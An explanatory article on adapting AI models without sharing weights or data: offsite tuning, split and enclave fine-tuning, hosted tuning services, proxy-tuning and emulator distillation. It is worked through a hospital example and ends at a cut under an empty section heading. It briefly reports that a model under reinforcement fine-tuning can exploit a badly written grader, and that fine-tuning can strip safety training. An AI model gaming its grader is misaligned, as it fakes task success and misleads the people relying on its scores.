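# Offsite tuning and fine-tuning AI models without disclosing their full weights

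## What does it mean to fine-tune a model without receiving its weights?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model on new data, to change its behaviour or teach it a skill. It normally needs the data and the model in the same place, which is awkward when they belong to different parties. The company that owns the model (the provider) may not want to share its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and the organisation that wants the model adapted (the user) may not want to share its data. Offsite tuning, split fine-tuning and fine-tuning inside hardware enclaves are ways to adapt the model while keeping most or all of the weights and data private.

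Suppose a hospital wants a provider's language model to draft discharge letters from patient records, using the hospital's own abbreviations and house style. Data-protection rules and the limits of patient consent make it difficult to upload the records. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) names both as ongoing obstacles to shared machine learning in medicine. The provider sells access to the model and will not give the hospital a copy.

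### Weights, layers and gradients

A language model is a neural network, and its weights set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up about 350 gigabytes. Anyone who has all the weights can run the model and change it without asking permission.

Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. Every layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, mixes information between tokens, transforms each token's numbers further, and passes the result on. These intermediate numbers are the activations. From the last ones the model computes a score for every possible next token, and the scores become probabilities. Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed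 learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, write the whole thing as nested functions, with L₀ the first layer and L_N the last:

F(data) = L_N(L_{N−1}(… L₀(data)))

Now suppose a record reads "discharged on 5 mg of apixaban", and the model, having read as far as "of", gives the name of the drug a probability of 2%. The training program computes a loss, a number that is large when the model gave the true next token a low probability. It then computes a gradient for each weight, meaning how fast, and in which direction, the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Each weight w takes a small step against its gradient g,

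w ← w − ηg

where η sets the size of the step. After many such steps over many letters, the model's predictions drift towards the way this hospital writes.

The program computes gradients from the last layer backwards, because an early layer affects the loss only through all the layers after it. So the hospital cannot usefully train a fragment of the model in isolation. The fragment needs activations from the layers before it and gradients from the layers after it. Either somebody has to run those other layers, as in split fine-tuning, or the hospital needs a substitute for them that yields roughly the right gradients, as in offsite tuning.

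Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which for a model of GPT-3's size means storing another 350 gigabytes for each task. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way round this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices, B and A, beside it. For an input x, the layer then computes

h = W₀x + BAx

W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is very small. Each of GPT-3's square attention matrices has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, B and A together hold 98,304. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model. Hu and colleagues applied this to two of the attention matrices in each layer, which cut the file that GPT-3 needs for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They found that quality was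 as good as with full fine-tuning, or better.

With LoRA alone, the hospital still needs the model's weights. The formula still includes W₀x, so whoever trains B and A must also run the frozen model. Training GPT-3 this way still took 350 gigabytes of memory, down from 1.2 terabytes. But LoRA keeps all the changes made by training on the hospital's data in one small, detachable file. The offsite-tuning literature calls the part of the model that the user trains an adapter. An adapter can be a file like this one or a few of the model's original layers.

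### Three aims

The provider's first aim is to keep the weights private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and notes that a developer cannot recall weights once it has published them. A provider that gives one hospital a full copy must rely indefinitely on that hospital and its security.

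The user wants to keep its data private, both when training the model and when using it. The hospital has old records that it wants to train on, and it will later type new patients' details into the finished model. A method may protect the old records but expose the new patients' details.

The third aim is that somebody can refuse a harmful job. Providers train their models to decline certain requests, and fine-tuning can undo that training or add dangerous skills. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes malicious fine-tuning of openly released models, after which a single modified copy can spread to many people. It also describes how harmless, commonly used datasets can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. The hospital's letters could do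 this without anyone at the hospital intending it or noticing. The public has a stake as well as the provider, since the people harmed may not be party to the contract.

The second and third aims are in tension, because a provider that cannot read the training data cannot check whether it consists of discharge letters.

Technical papers on these methods have mostly pursued the first two aims and left the third alone. When Xiao, Lin and Han (2023), in *Offsite-Tuning*, set out their privacy requirements, they name two parties to protect, the data owner and the model owner. Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, propose five measures for comparing designs:

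- the quality of the tuned model
- the privacy of the training data
- the privacy of the data that the user later feeds to the model
- the privacy of the provider's model
- the cost of communication

None of the five addresses what the user is training the model to do, or the possibility that the user has bad intentions. The adversary they model is a provider that follows the protocol but tries to reconstruct the user's text.

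### Five arrangements

With open weights, the provider publishes the model for anyone to download. The hospital can then fine-tune and run it on its own computers without sending any records elsewhere. But the provider can no longer withdraw the model or monitor what people do with it.

Hosted fine-tuning is the opposite arrangement and the commercial baseline. The hospital uploads its examples, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the hospital uses the result over the internet. The provider sees everything and can refuse the job. This option has become less available. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and its remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. After the May closure, the software company Tessl noted that businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini, and Anthropic's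 Claude through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service.

In offsite tuning, the provider sends the hospital an adapter and an emulator, which is a compressed and weaker copy of the rest of the model. The hospital trains the adapter against the emulator on its own machines and sends the adapter back. The provider then puts it into the full model to produce the plug-in model.

In split fine-tuning, the hospital runs the first few layers and often the last few, while the provider runs the large middle section. They exchange activations and gradients over the network at every training step, so both must take part throughout training.

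Enclave fine-tuning uses hardware to isolate a computation from the owner of the machine it runs on. The isolated environment, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, can issue an attestation, which is a signed proof of the hardware and code in use. The provider sends encrypted weights to the enclave, the hospital sends encrypted records, and ordinary fine-tuning takes place inside.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who sees the training data | Who runs the finished model |
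|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | The hospital | The hospital |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The provider | The hospital and the provider | The provider |
| Offsite tuning | The provider holds all of them; the hospital holds an adapter and a weaker copy of the rest | The hospital, though the provider receives the trained adapter | The provider |
| Split fine-tuning | The provider holds most layers; the hospital holds the first few and often the last few | The hospital, though the provider receives activations and gradients | Both, each running its own layers |
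| Enclave fine-tuning | The provider, with a protected copy inside the enclave | The hospital and the code inside the enclave | The enclave |

The last column matters because a method that keeps training data private can still expose data during use. In the standard form of offsite tuning, the hospital's old records stay at the hospital, but the provider hosts the plug-in model, so it receives every new patient's details in plain text. Shi and colleagues therefore give the method the worst possible score, 100 out of 100, for exposure of data during use. They propose a variant in which the user keeps the trained outer layers and sends only activations, which makes the finished model work like a split one. But in the same experiments, an attacker on the provider's side could rebuild most of the text from the activations of an undefended split model.

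The enclave row describes the fullest version of the arrangement, in which the whole job runs inside protected hardware. Shi and colleagues mention only a partial use of trusted hardware, which is to let the two halves of a split model share one machine, or even one graphics processor, so that the same volume of traffic takes less time.

### What "model privacy" usually means

In the offsite-tuning papers, "model privacy" usually means that the user's copy performs worse than the full model. This is a weaker condition than the user learning nothing about the weights, or too little to reconstruct them. Xiao and colleagues require the tuned emulator to score below the plug-in model, because otherwise users would be content with the emulator. *ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) calls this difference in performance "the key factor for model privacy". *GradOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2025)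 includes it in a mathematical objective that rewards a compression method for widening the gap between the user's tuned emulator and the provider's full model.

This is a reasonable measure of whether the provider still has something to sell, but as a measure of secrecy it can change even when the provider discloses the same weights. Xiao and colleagues applied offsite tuning to OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the tuned emulator scored 24.8% and the plug-in model 29.0%, a gap of 4.2 points. On SciQ, another set of science questions, the scores were 92.2% and 92.9%, a gap of 0.7 points. By this measure, the provider's privacy was six times better on OpenBookQA than on SciQ, although it had disclosed the same starting adapter and emulator in both cases.

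Shi and colleagues use a different proxy for risk, the number of original layers the provider shares. This at least describes what is disclosed, but it does not measure how much someone could do with those layers. They do not measure the risk from sharing the emulator, which reveals more about the model than the outer layers do.

### Origins

The oldest of the ideas behind these methods is federated learning, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues developed at Google and described in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to train models on the data on people's phones, such as photographs and typed messages. A central server sends the current model to a selection of phones, each phone trains it on its own data, and the server averages the results into a new model and repeats the round. The raw data never leaves the phone, but every participant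 receives the full model, so federated learning does not protect the provider's weights. It also requires each participant to train the entire model, which is plausible for a small keyboard model but unrealistic for one the size of GPT-3.

Split learning divides the network between two parties. Gupta and Raskar, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a data owner, Alice, and a supercomputer operator, Bob. Alice would not share her data, while Bob would control the network's design and keep some of the weights needed to use it, so split learning involved withholding part of a model from the start. They also showed that splitting the network doesn't change the result of training, because the two parts perform the same calculations in the same order as the whole. Vepakomma and colleagues then developed versions for hospitals, including a U-shaped one in which the data owner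 holds the last layers as well as the first, so that diagnoses used as training labels also stay private.

In Gupta and Raskar's scheme, both parties began from random weights, so neither had a valuable model to guard at the outset, whereas the owner of a large pre-trained language model does. Such models also made the user's shortage of computing power a more pressing problem. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this shortage and privacy as equally important reasons for splitting them.

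Xiao and colleagues, also at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced offsite tuning in 2023 with the explicit goal of keeping both a finished, proprietary model secret and the data private. Split learning requires constant communication during training, whereas in offsite tuning the two sides exchange files only once before training and once after it. The later *ScaleOT* and *GradOT* papers kept this procedure but changed how the provider makes the emulator. The original experiments included OPT-6.7B and BLOOM-7.1B, language models with around 7 billion weights each. They are about a twenty-fifth the size of GPT-3, which Xiao and colleagues used to illustrate the problem.

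## What can a user change through a provider's service alone?

The simplest way to adapt a model is to write better instructions. The hospital could put its list of abbreviations and a few good letters into every prompt. Google Cloud advises customers to try this first, and to fine-tune if prompts don't work well enough and they have about 100 or more labelled examples.

### A hosted job from upload to use

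Google's service for its Gemini models is a typical example of hosted fine-tuning. The hospital puts its examples in a single file, one per line, each pairing a doctor's notes with the letter the hospital would have wanted. It uploads the file to Google's cloud storage, chooses a base model and picks the region where the job will run. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. The hospital can also set the number of passes through the file, the size of the adapter and a multiplier for the step size η, though Google suggests leaving these settings alone on a first attempt.

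Google's machines train the model and save snapshots of it along the way, called checkpoints. The hospital can use an earlier checkpoint if the last one performs worse on letters it held back for testing. When training ends, the hospital receives the tuned model's name and an address where it can send a patient's notes and get a letter back, but it doesn't receive the weights. For Gemini 3 and later models, Google charges 1.5 times the base model's price for these requests, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. Shorter prompts offset some of the increase, since the hospital no longer has to include the abbreviations and sample letters each time.

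The hospital can control the encryption key for the stored files, but the training machines still have to read the text.

### Training methods

The job above is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate finished examples. Preference tuning instead uses pairs of answers with the better one marked, so a doctor could choose between two draft letters rather than write one. A common version is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

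Reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't need finished letters. The model writes several candidates from the same notes, a program called a grader, or reward function, scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring candidates more likely. The hospital's grader might check that every drug in the notes appears in the letter at the right dose. According to Google Cloud, the usual dataset is dozens to a few hundred prompts, compared with hundreds to thousands of examples for supervised tuning. The model can learn to exploit a badly written grader. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* tells customers to suspect this when scores on the training data and on held-back data diverge.

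Where the grader runs affects how much the user has to reveal. Microsoft runs the customer's grading code on its own machines, with no network access and a two-minute limit. In May 2026 it was still privately testing graders that run on a remote server. Amazon already lets customers of one service, Nova Forge, keep the grader in their own environment and connect it to the training job over the network. Examples in *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, include physics simulators and companies' internal software. With a remote grader, the hospital could keep its drug database and checking rules private, but it would still have to upload the notes used as prompts.

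### Which models can users tune?

By late 2026 the main services differed a good deal in the models they would tune and in what happened to the result.

| Service | Models open to tuning | Methods | Where the tuned model ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 versions, for existing active customers | Supervised | OpenAI's servers, until it retires the base model |
| Microsoft (as of May 2026) | o4-mini; GPT-5 in private preview | Reinforcement | Microsoft's cloud |
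| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash and two Flash-Lite models | Supervised; preference on some Gemini models; reinforcement on 3.5 Flash | An address on Google's cloud |
| Amazon, closed models | Nova, including unfinished versions | Supervised, reinforcement and continued pre-training | Storage that Amazon manages |
| Amazon, open-weight models | Ergo, Qwen, Gemma, Nemotron | Supervised, preference and reinforcement | The customer's own cloud account |
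| Thinking Machines | Inkling, Qwen and other open-weight models | Supervised and reinforcement | The customer can download the adapter |

The last column mostly depends on whether the base model is open. A LoRA adapter for Qwen, a family of Chinese open-weight models, is useful outside the service because anyone can download the weights it attaches to. An adapter for Gemini would do nothing without Gemini's weights.

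Amazon's closed Nova models are the clearest case of a provider keeping the resulting model. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) announced a service that lets customers start from unfinished checkpoints of Nova as well as the finished model. A customer can pick a checkpoint from pre-training, when a model learns from a very large body of general text, and mix its own data with Amazon's. The hospital could then use decades of clinical notes that nobody has paired with example answers. AWS argues that a model learns a new field more easily at this stage, and that mixing in Amazon's data helps it keep its general abilities. VentureBeat reported that at launch the service covered only Nova 2 Lite, one of the smaller models.

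This allows a deeper change to the model than ordinary hosted tuning, but the customer still doesn't get the weights. AWS advertises that "your data and custom models stay in your own AWS account". AWS's *Iterative Training* states more exactly that tuned versions go into "escrow" storage in accounts that AWS manages, because Nova's weights are proprietary. The customer pays for the storage and can run the stored model, train it further or connect other AWS services to it.

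A model tuned through OpenAI's service keeps running until the company retires its base model, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and the reasoning model o4-mini had a shutdown date of October 23, 2026. A LoRA adapter can't simply move to a successor, because its matrices are corrections to one particular set of weights. The customer has to train again, and OpenAI is ending new training jobs. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer with models built on GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money had been wasted. The developer also noted that supervised training was available only for GPT-4.1 versions, and reinforcement training only for o4-mini.

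Ordinary customers appear to be unable to tune the strongest closed models. Google launched four Gemini 4 models on its business platform between October 13 and November 18, 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for that autumn announce tuning for older and smaller models, most recently Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, but for none of the Gemini 4 models. At OpenAI, a reply in the forum thread *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026) confirmed in April that the GPT-5 family was not on the list of tunable models. The nearest exception is Microsoft's private preview of GPT-5, a version from August 2025. The evidence for Anthropic's Claude is thinner. Tessl reported that Amazon's Bedrock still offered Claude tuning, but when Google added Claude Fable 5.2 to its platform in November, it announced a faster mode and no tuning.

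Open-weight models narrow the performance gap with closed models. Amazon (2026) released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1 and tested it on software tasks from Amazon's own businesses. Ergo scored 65.4, below the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 (85.3) and GPT-6 Astra (80.8) but above the older GPT-5.5 (55.3). Amazon also lists Mistral Large 4 among Ergo's open-weight competitors, so users can tune that model without relying on Mistral's own service.

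On a narrow task, tuning may more than make up the difference. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries says that its customised Nova 2 Lite beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points at producing equivalent function calls and by 16 at writing new code. This claim is a testimonial on an Amazon sales page, and Sonnet 4.5 is no longer a leading model, so it is weak evidence about how tuned small models compare with today's best. But writing discharge letters in a house style is also a narrow task, so the hospital may not need the strongest model.

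### Writing the training loop on someone else's hardware

In most hosted services, the user chooses a few settings and the provider's program does the rest. Thinking Machines offers more control through a service called Tinker. According to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025), the user writes ordinary Python code, and Thinking Machines allocates the processors, schedules the work and stores the checkpoints.

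The worked example in Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 502* fine-tunes Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, using LoRA at rank 16. The hospital's version would go like this:

1. The hospital's program asks Tinker to attach a new adapter to the base model.
2. It converts a batch of notes and letters to tokens and sends them with a "forward-backward" call. Tinker computes the loss and keeps a gradient for every adapter weight.
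3. It sends an "optimiser step" call with a learning rate. Tinker then moves the adapter's weights. The tutorial uses Adam, a method that adjusts the step for each weight according to its recent gradients.
4. After as many rounds as it likes, the program calls "save" and can download the adapter.

The hospital decides what happens between these calls. It can change the mix of examples halfway through, alter the learning rate, or stop when a doctor dislikes the latest drafts. When Tinker opened to everyone in December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a new tool for sending test prompts to a model during training. Sampling also lets users control their own reinforcement learning loop. The hospital requests several letters, scores them on its own computers, and sends them back with a loss that favours the better ones.

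In the tutorial, the finished adapter is a file of about 146 megabytes, while the base model would take up roughly 8 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The user can attach the file to a copy of Qwen on its own hardware and no longer needs Thinking Machines. Training through the service saves more hardware when the model is bigger. SiliconANGLE reported that Tinker had added Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights and which very few hospitals could train themselves.

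Tinker doesn't solve the hospital's privacy problem, because the notes and letters still go to Thinking Machines as tokens. It also doesn't help anyone tune a model whose weights are secret, because the company built it for open-weight models. The company's own model, Inkling, is open-weight too. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company published the full weights in July 2026 and offered tuning on Tinker at the same time. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Thinking Machines said Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", and recommended it as a base for customisation.

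However, the calls don't require open weights. The gradients stay on the server, and the user sees an adapter only if the service allows a download. A provider with a closed model could offer the same calls and keep both the base and the adapter, as Amazon does with tuned versions of Nova. AWS now advertises "training sessions" for customers who want to write their own training loops. So a user can have fine control over training without holding the weights, as long as the provider offers it and the user agrees to send the data.

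### Steering the model's outputs

Another approach leaves the large model's weights alone and adjusts its scores as it writes. In proxy-tuning, the user fine-tunes a small model, the proxy, on its own machines. The large model, the tuned proxy and an untuned copy of the proxy then all read the same text. Each produces a list of logits, the raw scores for every possible next token, and a program combines them:

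s = s_large + (s_tuned − s_untuned)

The usual formula turns the combined scores into probabilities, with token i getting

p_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

Suppose there are only three possible next words after "take one", and the hospital's house style is to write "tab".

| | tablet | tab | pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model's logits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuned small model's logits | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Untuned small model's logits | 1 | 0 | 0 |
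| Combined logits | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Large model's probabilities | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Combined probabilities | 25.9% | 70.5% | 3.5% |

Fine-tuning raised the small model's score for "tab" by two and left the others unchanged. The method makes the same change to the large model's scores, which raises the probability of "tab" from about 25% to 71%. If the program added the tuned small model's logits without subtracting the untuned ones, it would also add the small model's original score for "tablet". The result would be (3, 3, 0), with "tablet" and "tab" tied.

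Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) gave a theoretical reason for this arithmetic in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. Reinforcement tuning often penalises a model for moving far from its starting point. With a reward r(x, y) for giving answer y to prompt x, and a penalty of strength β, the ideal tuned model satisfies

log p_tuned(y|x) = log p_base(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

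where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The difference between a tuned model and its base therefore acts as a record of the reward. One can take that record from a small pair of models and apply it to a large base, which Mitchell and colleagues call emulated fine-tuning. (Their "emulator" is this combination of models, and has nothing to do with the compressed copy used in offsite tuning.) They found that a larger base model mainly improved factual accuracy, while fine-tuning at a larger scale mainly improved helpfulness.

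In the best-known early result, Alisa Liu, Xiaochuang Han and colleagues (*Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, 2024) steered the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, with a pair of 7-billion-weight versions, one plain and one tuned for chat. Across tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety, this closed 88% of the gap between the plain 70B model and the 70B chat version that Meta had tuned directly. Llama 2 is several generations old, and the small chat model had learned general chat behaviour from Meta's large tuning effort, so the figure may not hold for a proxy tuned on a few hundred discharge letters.

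### Changing outputs or changing layers

A more recent paper, *FedProxy* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), compares proxy-tuning with putting trained weights back into the large model. Fan and colleagues made a small model by removing half the layers of LLaMA2-7B and trained it on data divided among several simulated users. They then transferred what it had learned to the full model in two ways. In the parameter plug-in, the trained layers replaced the matching layers of the full model. In proxy-tuning, the full model kept its weights, and the small model was used to shift the full model's logits. They tested both methods on four sets of multiple-choice questions and on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of tests in which a model classifies sentences, for example by sentiment.

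| Average accuracy | Question answering | GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, untuned | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Parameter plug-in | 59.4% | 80.4% |
| Proxy-tuning | 56.7% | 87.3% |
| Full model, tuned directly on all the data | 65.9% | 88.6% |

The share of gain recovered is a method's improvement divided by the improvement from direct fine-tuning. On the questions, the plug-in recovered 67% and proxy-tuning recovered 54%. On GLUE, proxy-tuning recovered more, at 96% compared with 76% for the plug-in.

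Fan and colleagues suggest that changing the layers better preserves complex reasoning, while shifting logits may be enough for classification. Their other results suggest a simpler explanation, that the large model adds less when the tuned small model already does well. On GLUE, the small model scored 86.0% by itself, and proxy-tuning added only 1.3 points. On the questions, the small model scored only 42.6% alone, and the large model's knowledge helped considerably under either method. The plug-in did worse on GLUE than the small model it came from, perhaps because the trained layers had to work with neighbouring layers that were absent during training.

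Both methods performed much worse with a smaller proxy. When Fan and colleagues removed 70% of the layers instead of 50%, the overall average fell from 69.9% to 56.7% for the plug-in and from 72.0% to 60.5% for proxy-tuning. They conclude that compression caused most of the decline, regardless of how the learning was transferred back to the large model.

The two methods also differ in what the provider must hand over. For the plug-in, the provider must give the user some of its own layers to train. Proxy-tuning can use an independent small model, though in this experiment the proxy also consisted of layers from the large model.

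### What proxy-tuning needs

The exact method needs the large model's logits for the whole vocabulary at every step. Log-probabilities work equally well, because they differ from the logits by a constant that cancels out. A service that returns only text is not enough, and a list of the few most likely tokens allows an approximation at best. Providers have a reason to withhold full logits, which can reveal part of the weights.

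The models must also share a vocabulary. The program adds the scores position by position, so the 500th number in each list has to refer to the same token. Models from different developers often split text differently, so in practice the user needs a small model from the same family, which the provider of a closed model may never have released.

Finally, two extra models have to run for every token. The work per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so two 7B proxies beside a 70B model add about 20% to the work. Each proxy in Fan and colleagues' experiment was half the size of the full model, so running both would about double the work. The plug-in adds no work when the finished model runs, because that model is the same size as before.

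If the provider does return full logits, the hospital can do the addition itself. Its old records and tuned proxy then stay on its own computers, which protects them better than any of the hosted services above can. But the hospital must send each chosen token back before the provider can score the next one, so a 500-token letter takes 500 network exchanges. The provider still reads the new patient's notes, because the large model needs them to write the letter.

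## How does offsite tuning work?

Unlike proxy-tuning, offsite tuning changes some of the large model's own layers. The emulator that Xiao and colleagues give the user has to be good enough for training those layers, but not good enough to replace the real model.

### The procedure

The method divides the model into a bottom adapter A₁ (the layers nearest the input), a frozen middle E, and a top adapter A₂ (the layers nearest the output). For an input x, the full model computes

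M(x) = A₂(E(A₁(x)))

For the hospital, the job would run as follows:

1. The provider compresses E into an emulator, E*.
2. It sends the hospital A₁, E* and A₂. Stacked in that order, they form a complete but weaker language model that the hospital can run on its own computers.
3. The hospital feeds its notes and letters through the stack and computes gradients in the usual way, but it updates only A₁ and A₂.
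4. It sends the trained adapters, A₁′ and A₂′, to the provider.
5. The provider puts them on either side of the original middle. The plug-in model is A₂′(E(A₁′(x))).

The hospital has to make its choices during training without seeing the plug-in model. If it trains several versions of the adapters with different learning rates, it can compare them only by how well they work with the emulator. Xiao and colleagues followed the same restriction in their experiments. They tried five learning rates and reported the plug-in result for the one that worked best with the emulator, even if another might have suited the full model better.

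Offsite tuning puts trainable layers at both ends of the model because different depths of a transformer handle different levels of abstraction, and the provider doesn't know in advance which levels a customer's task will need. For the same number of trainable layers, training both ends worked much better than training only the top or only the bottom. Adding more trainable layers did little to close the remaining gap with full fine-tuning, so the method uses two at each end for language models.

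The user doesn't have to retrain those four layers in full. Xiao and colleagues also added LoRA matrices to them, which reduced the number of trainable weights in OPT-1.3B from 201 million to 590,000 with almost no loss of quality.

### Three conditions

Xiao and colleagues require a working scheme to meet three conditions:

- The plug-in model must beat the full model's zero-shot score, or the tuning has achieved nothing.
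- The plug-in model must beat the tuned emulator, which is the usual test of model privacy.
- The plug-in model must come close to full fine-tuning, or the user gives up too much quality in exchange for privacy.

On OpenBookQA, OPT-1.3B's plug-in model scored 29.0%, which was 4.2 points higher than the tuned emulator. OPT-1.3B scored 23.4% before tuning and 31.4% with full fine-tuning. These scores meet the first two conditions. It is unclear whether they meet the third, because Xiao and colleagues set no threshold for what counts as close.

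The hospital and the provider could check the first two conditions once the plug-in model was running, but not the third, which requires the full fine-tuning run on the hospital's data that they are trying to avoid. Researchers can check it because they use public datasets and open models. But Xiao and colleagues lacked the hardware to fully fine-tune their two models of around 7 billion weights, so they tested only the first two conditions on those.

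The second and third conditions trade off against each other because a more faithful emulator gives better gradients but is also a better model for the user to keep.

### Making an emulator by dropping layers

The simplest emulator is the frozen middle with some of its layers removed. If the middle has m layers and the provider wants to keep k of them, it numbers the layers from 0 to m − 1 and keeps those at positions

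i_j = ⌊j × (m − 1)/(k − 1)⌋ for j = 0, 1, …, k − 1

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The rule spaces the kept layers as evenly as possible and always includes the first and last.

OPT-1.3B has 24 layers. Two adapter layers at each end leave 20 in the middle, of which Xiao and colleagues kept 8. The spacing between the kept layers is therefore 19/7, or about 2.71.

| j | j × 19/7 | Position kept | Layer in the full model, counting from 1 |
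|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.71 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.43 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 8.14 | 8 | 11 |
| 4 | 10.86 | 10 | 13 |
| 5 | 13.57 | 13 | 16 |
| 6 | 16.29 | 16 | 19 |
| 7 | 19 | 19 | 22 |

The user trains layers 1, 2, 23 and 24 and holds the eight layers in the table fixed. Xiao and colleagues write this arrangement as 2-8-2. The provider never shares the other twelve layers.

A model can still work with some layers removed because each transformer layer adds its result to its input rather than replacing it. If the provider removes layer 4, layer 5 receives the output of layer 3, which has the same format as layer 4's output and lacks only layer 4's addition. Errors build up as the provider removes more layers, but the model still works after the first removal.

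### Distilling the emulator

The provider can then train the shortened middle to imitate the original, a process called distillation. It runs ordinary text through A₁, passes the resulting activations through both E and E*, and adjusts E* to reduce the difference between their outputs:

L_distill = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖E*(xᵢ) − E(xᵢ)‖²

Here xᵢ is the activations A₁ produces from the i-th sample of text, N is the number of samples, and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. The text is general data of the kind used in pre-training, so this step needs nothing from the hospital. Xiao and colleagues made one pass through a thirtieth of the Pile, a large public collection of text.

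The emulator's eight layers are exact copies of the provider's layers unless distillation changes them to make up for the twelve missing ones.

Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of distillation on Wikipedia text using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. For OPT-1.3B, distillation improved the plug-in model from 14.63 to 13.15 and the tuned emulator from 18.44 to 15.54, so the gap between them shrank from 3.8 to 2.4. For GPT2-XL, an older model with 48 layers, the gap shrank from 10.8 to 2.7. Distillation therefore improves the provider's plug-in model but also gives the user a better emulator. Xiao and colleagues warn that it may take too much computation for larger models.

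### Why approximate gradients can be enough

Suppose that g is the gradient the hospital would get for its adapter weights w from the full model, and g* is the one it gets from the emulator. If it takes a small step of size η against g*, the full model's loss ℓ changes to roughly

ℓ(w − ηg*) ≈ ℓ(w) − η(g · g*)

where g · g* multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The loss falls whenever that sum is positive. The emulator's gradient can be the wrong length and point somewhat to one side, as long as it points broadly the same way as the true one.

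A toy model with one adapter weight, a, shows why offsite tuning works and where it goes wrong. The model multiplies its input by a and then by a frozen middle weight of 2. The emulator uses 1.6 instead of 2. The input is 1, the correct output is 4, a starts at 1, and the loss is half the squared error.

- The full model predicts 2, so its gradient for a is 2 × (2 − 4) = −4.
- The emulator predicts 1.6, so its gradient is 1.6 × (1.6 − 4) = −3.84.

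The first steps are almost identical. But if training continues until the emulator gets the right answer, a reaches 2.5, whereas the correct value for the full model is 2. The plug-in model then predicts 2 × 2.5 = 5. Its error has fallen from 2 to 1, but full fine-tuning would have reduced it to zero. The adapter has learned the task, but also to compensate for a flaw in the emulator that the full model doesn't have.

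The toy model fails the second condition, because the tuned emulator is exactly right and the plug-in model isn't. In a real model, the full middle holds knowledge that the emulator lacks, and offsite tuning works when this knowledge helps the plug-in model more than the mismatch hurts it.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that the method's theoretical basis was unclear. *CRaSh* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) later provided some evidence by comparing adapters trained through an emulator with the result of full fine-tuning. Its plots of the loss for mixtures of the two sets of weights showed that both lay in the same region of low loss, or basin, connected by a straight line within it. The model's starting weights were in that basin too. This suggests that the emulator only has to guide the adapters a short way through a region of low loss. But a plot in one or two dimensions shows very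 little of a space with over a billion, and it doesn't predict which emulators will work.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *EMLoC*, tackle the mismatch directly, though for a user who has the full weights and only lacks the memory to train them. They compress each weight matrix W into a smaller version W_E, train a LoRA change Λ beside it, and then correct that change before adding it to W. For an input x on which the LoRA change has an effect, the corrected change Λ_c should satisfy

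x(W + Λ_c) = x(W_E + Λ)

so that xΛ_c = xΛ − x(W − W_E). In words, they subtract whatever the full matrix adds beyond its compressed version, but only for inputs that the LoRA change acts on. They also limit the size of the correction.

This correction wouldn't help with standard offsite tuning. The hospital's adapter layers arrive uncompressed, so W and W_E are the same there and the correction is zero. The mismatch comes from the compressed layers in between. A provider could use the correction if it let the hospital attach LoRA matrices to those layers too, since the provider has both versions of each weight matrix.

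### Why quantization and pruning failed

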